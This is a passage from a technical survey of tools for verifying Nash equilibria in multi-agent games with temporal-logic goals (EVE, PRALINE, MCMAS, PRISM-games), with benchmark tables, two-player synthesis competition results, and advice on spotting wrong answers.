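Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, use such a method. They start from a system of agents with LTL goals and a further LTL property φ, and pose three problems:

- **Non-Emptiness:** Does the system have a Nash equilibrium?
- **E-Nash:** Does φ hold in some Nash equilibrium?
- **A-Nash:** Does φ hold in every Nash equilibrium?

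This is rational verification without a leader, so every agent may deviate. Ordinary model checking would test φ on all plays, including those that self-interested agents have no reason to produce.

All three problems are 2EXPTIME-complete. The tool EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment) solves them for concurrent games. It combines the game graph with a parity automaton for each goal and solves one zero-sum parity game per player. It then tries each set W of possible winners, as in turn-based parity games. Because moves are simultaneous, it keeps only the joint moves after which the others could still punish any deviating player outside W. Finally, it searches the remaining graph for a path on which everyone in W wins and, for E-Nash, φ holds.

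For A-Nash, EVE searches for an equilibrium that violates φ. Strategies in EVE can depend on past actions, so the players always know whom to punish. The running time is polynomial in the number of game states, exponential in the number of players and doubly exponential in the length of the goals. Gutierrez and colleagues found that building the parity game was the bottleneck, so the faster algorithms of 2026 for solving parity games would not remove it.

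### Tools for several players

Published tests mainly compare EVE with PRALINE, which uses the suspect game, and with the MCMAS family of model checkers. *MCMAS-SLK* (2014) presents the family member that accepts SL formulas, including formulas about what agents know. PRISM-games handles games with chance. EAGLE only checks a profile that the user supplies.

| Tool | Input | Equilibria | Strategies |
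|---|---|---|---|
| EVE | Modules in the language SRML, with LTL goals | Pure Nash | Finite memory, actions visible |
| PRALINE | A concurrent game graph with Büchi or similar goals | Pure Nash | Memory allowed, only states visible |
| MCMAS-SLK | Agents in the language ISPL and an SL formula | Any that the formula expresses, including Nash | Memoryless, only states visible |
| PRISM-games | A concurrent game with probabilities and rewards | Subgame-perfect with the best total payoff, or correlated | Randomised |
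| EAGLE | Agents with branching-time goals, and a profile | Checks whether the profile is a Nash equilibrium | Supplied by the user |

An SRML module lists its variables and guarded commands, which are rules such as "if p and q are true, the module may set q to false". *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) cites VITAMIN and STV, two tools for verifying multi-agent systems.

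Gutierrez and colleagues timed three of the tools on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory and a two-hour limit. In one case study, servers switch between serving clients and exchanging updates ("gossip"), and each server's goal is to gossip infinitely often. In the other, agents vote on who may write to shared data. Each cell gives the time in seconds for Non-Emptiness and then for E-Nash, and a dash means the tool ran out of time.

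| Case study | Agents | States | Edges | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.42 / 3.5 | 0.76 / 548 | 761 / 3,258 |
| Gossip | 6 | 64 | 729 | 17 / 634 | 255 / – | – / – |
| Gossip | 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697 / – | – / – | – / – |
| Voting | 4 | 5 | 48 | 0.34 / 1.7 | 0.56 / 66 | 2.0 / 4.2 |
| Voting | 6 | 7 | 256 | 5.9 / 14 | 94 / – | – / – |
| Voting | 8 | 9 | 1,280 | 167 / 486 | – / – | – / – |

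The E-Nash comparison favours EVE, because the other two tools do not support the problem directly. To use those tools, Gutierrez and colleagues added two players who both win if φ holds and otherwise play matching pennies. The larger game has an equilibrium exactly when φ holds in some equilibrium of the original game, but the extra players make it harder to solve.

PRISM-games takes a different kind of query. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, extended it to any number of coalitions. For example,

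⟨⟨1 : 2 : 3⟩⟩max=? (P[F g₁] + P[F g₂] + P[F g₃])

treats three players as separate sides, each maximising the probability of reaching its own goal, and asks for the highest total in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The method requires that, with probability 1, play reaches a point after which nobody's result can change. For goals without a time limit, it computes ε-equilibria.

A good answer to such a query does not rule out a poor equilibrium. In an example from the same paper, three investors can each put €0, €5 or €10 into a fund, which multiplies the money by a factor f and shares it equally. If f is 3, each investor gets back their own investment plus what the others put in. Their own choice therefore does not affect their profit, and every combination of investments is an equilibrium, although the paper lists only two. The best total profit is €60, but the players could also settle on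 an equilibrium with a total profit of €0.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, describe later additions to PRISM-games that let it look for the fairest equilibrium, meaning the one with the smallest difference between payoffs, and for correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate through a random signal. In their example, three cars meet at a crossing, and car 2's path conflicts with the other two. The total payoff is highest when car 2 yields, which gives payoffs of (5, −5, 5). The fairest Nash equilibrium gives about (−9.3, −9.9, −9.3), which is worse for every car, and cars 2 and 3 collide about once in 500 times. If a shared coin toss decides who yields, each car's expected payoff is 0 and no cars collide. Choosing an equilibrium for fairness can thus give a bad result when the players have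 no common signal.

### Tools for two players

Software for two-player synthesis is much more mature than software for equilibria. In the annual competition SYNTCOMP, tools must decide whether a system can meet a given LTL specification against every environment. The tool ltlsynt won in 2025 by solving 1,297 problems, two more than SemML.

*SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) tests a new version of SemML on the 1,585 problems of the 2025 competition, with 30 minutes for each. SemML 2.0 decided 1,412 of them, compared with 1,346 for Strix, a former winner, and 1,319 for ltlsynt. When the tools also had to build a circuit, they solved 1,375, 1,330 and 1,213 respectively. These totals understate the differences, because every tool solved 924 of the problems within ten seconds and none solved another 128. SemML builds the parity game piece by piece and uses machine learning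 only to choose which part to explore next, so a poor choice can slow it down but cannot make the answer wrong.

In *Natural Synthesis*, Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose reasoning models write the circuits. A model checker tested each circuit and returned any run that violated the specification, so that the reasoning model could repair the circuit. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of 1,586 problems at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of repair. For impossible specifications, the reasoning model had to supply a strategy for the environment, which the checker could test in the same way.

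This approach could in principle find equilibria too. A model would propose a profile, and the checker would search for a profitable deviation and return any it found so that the model could repair the profile. When a two-player specification is unrealisable, determinacy ensures that the environment has a winning strategy, which can be checked. But no single strategy proves that a multiplayer game has no equilibrium, or that a property holds in every equilibrium.

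### Signs of a wrong answer

EVE and PRALINE accept equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. With yes-or-no goals, an equilibrium in which everyone wins needs no threats. If someone loses, the designer should inspect the strategies just after that player deviates. If the players punishing the deviation give up goals they could still achieve, and their owners can reprogram them, the equilibrium is unreliable.

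A property can also hold in every equilibrium only because no equilibrium exists. EVE returns yes to an A-Nash query when it finds no equilibrium that violates φ, so it returns yes for every φ in matching pennies. Running Non-Emptiness first detects this case. An ordinary model checker can also show whether φ holds on every play, regardless of equilibrium. In the gossip study, Gutierrez and colleagues verified that in every equilibrium some server is serving clients infinitely often. The rules alone ensure this, since servers that are all gossiping must return to serving at the next step.

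Surprisingly good results are worth checking by hand. For the voting protocol, Gutierrez and colleagues report that in every equilibrium each agent's requests succeed infinitely often. As they describe the rules, a request needs a majority, except that the last agent in the queue always succeeds. If there are at least three agents and all of them always vote no, no agent can change a result alone, so this is an equilibrium in which only the last agent's requests succeed.

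A sudden jump in running time usually means that memories are multiplying. Each additional gossip server only doubles the number of states, but EVE's time for Non-Emptiness grew by a factor of 12 from six servers to seven, and by a factor of 23 from seven to eight. Small changes to a formula can have a similar effect. In a test with two robots crossing a grid, the average time to find a collision-free equilibrium rose from 1.6 to 22.5 seconds when the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 5 × 5. Each coordinate then needed a third bit, which lengthened the formula for avoiding collisions.

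A timeout does not indicate whether an equilibrium exists, and restricting the memory of strategies to avoid a timeout can change the answer. In one series of games that all have equilibria, MCMAS found equilibria in the games with six and nine states but reported none in the game with twelve, because it considers only memoryless strategies.

Answers can also change when actions become hidden. In another series, EVE found an equilibrium at every size, while PRALINE found none. Both results were correct for the model each tool uses, since players in PRALINE see only the states, not the actions. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) studies this difference using bisimilar graphs, in which every move in one has a matching move in the other. In the earlier game with A, B and C, splitting the vertex s into two identical copies, one for each possible deviator, gives a bisimilar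 graph. In this graph, the plan in which A and B both keep is an equilibrium even if actions are hidden. EVE accepts the plan in both graphs. If the real components cannot see each other's actions, EVE may report an equilibrium that does not hold for them. A state-based tool is then safer, as long as the model does not split states that the components cannot tell apart.
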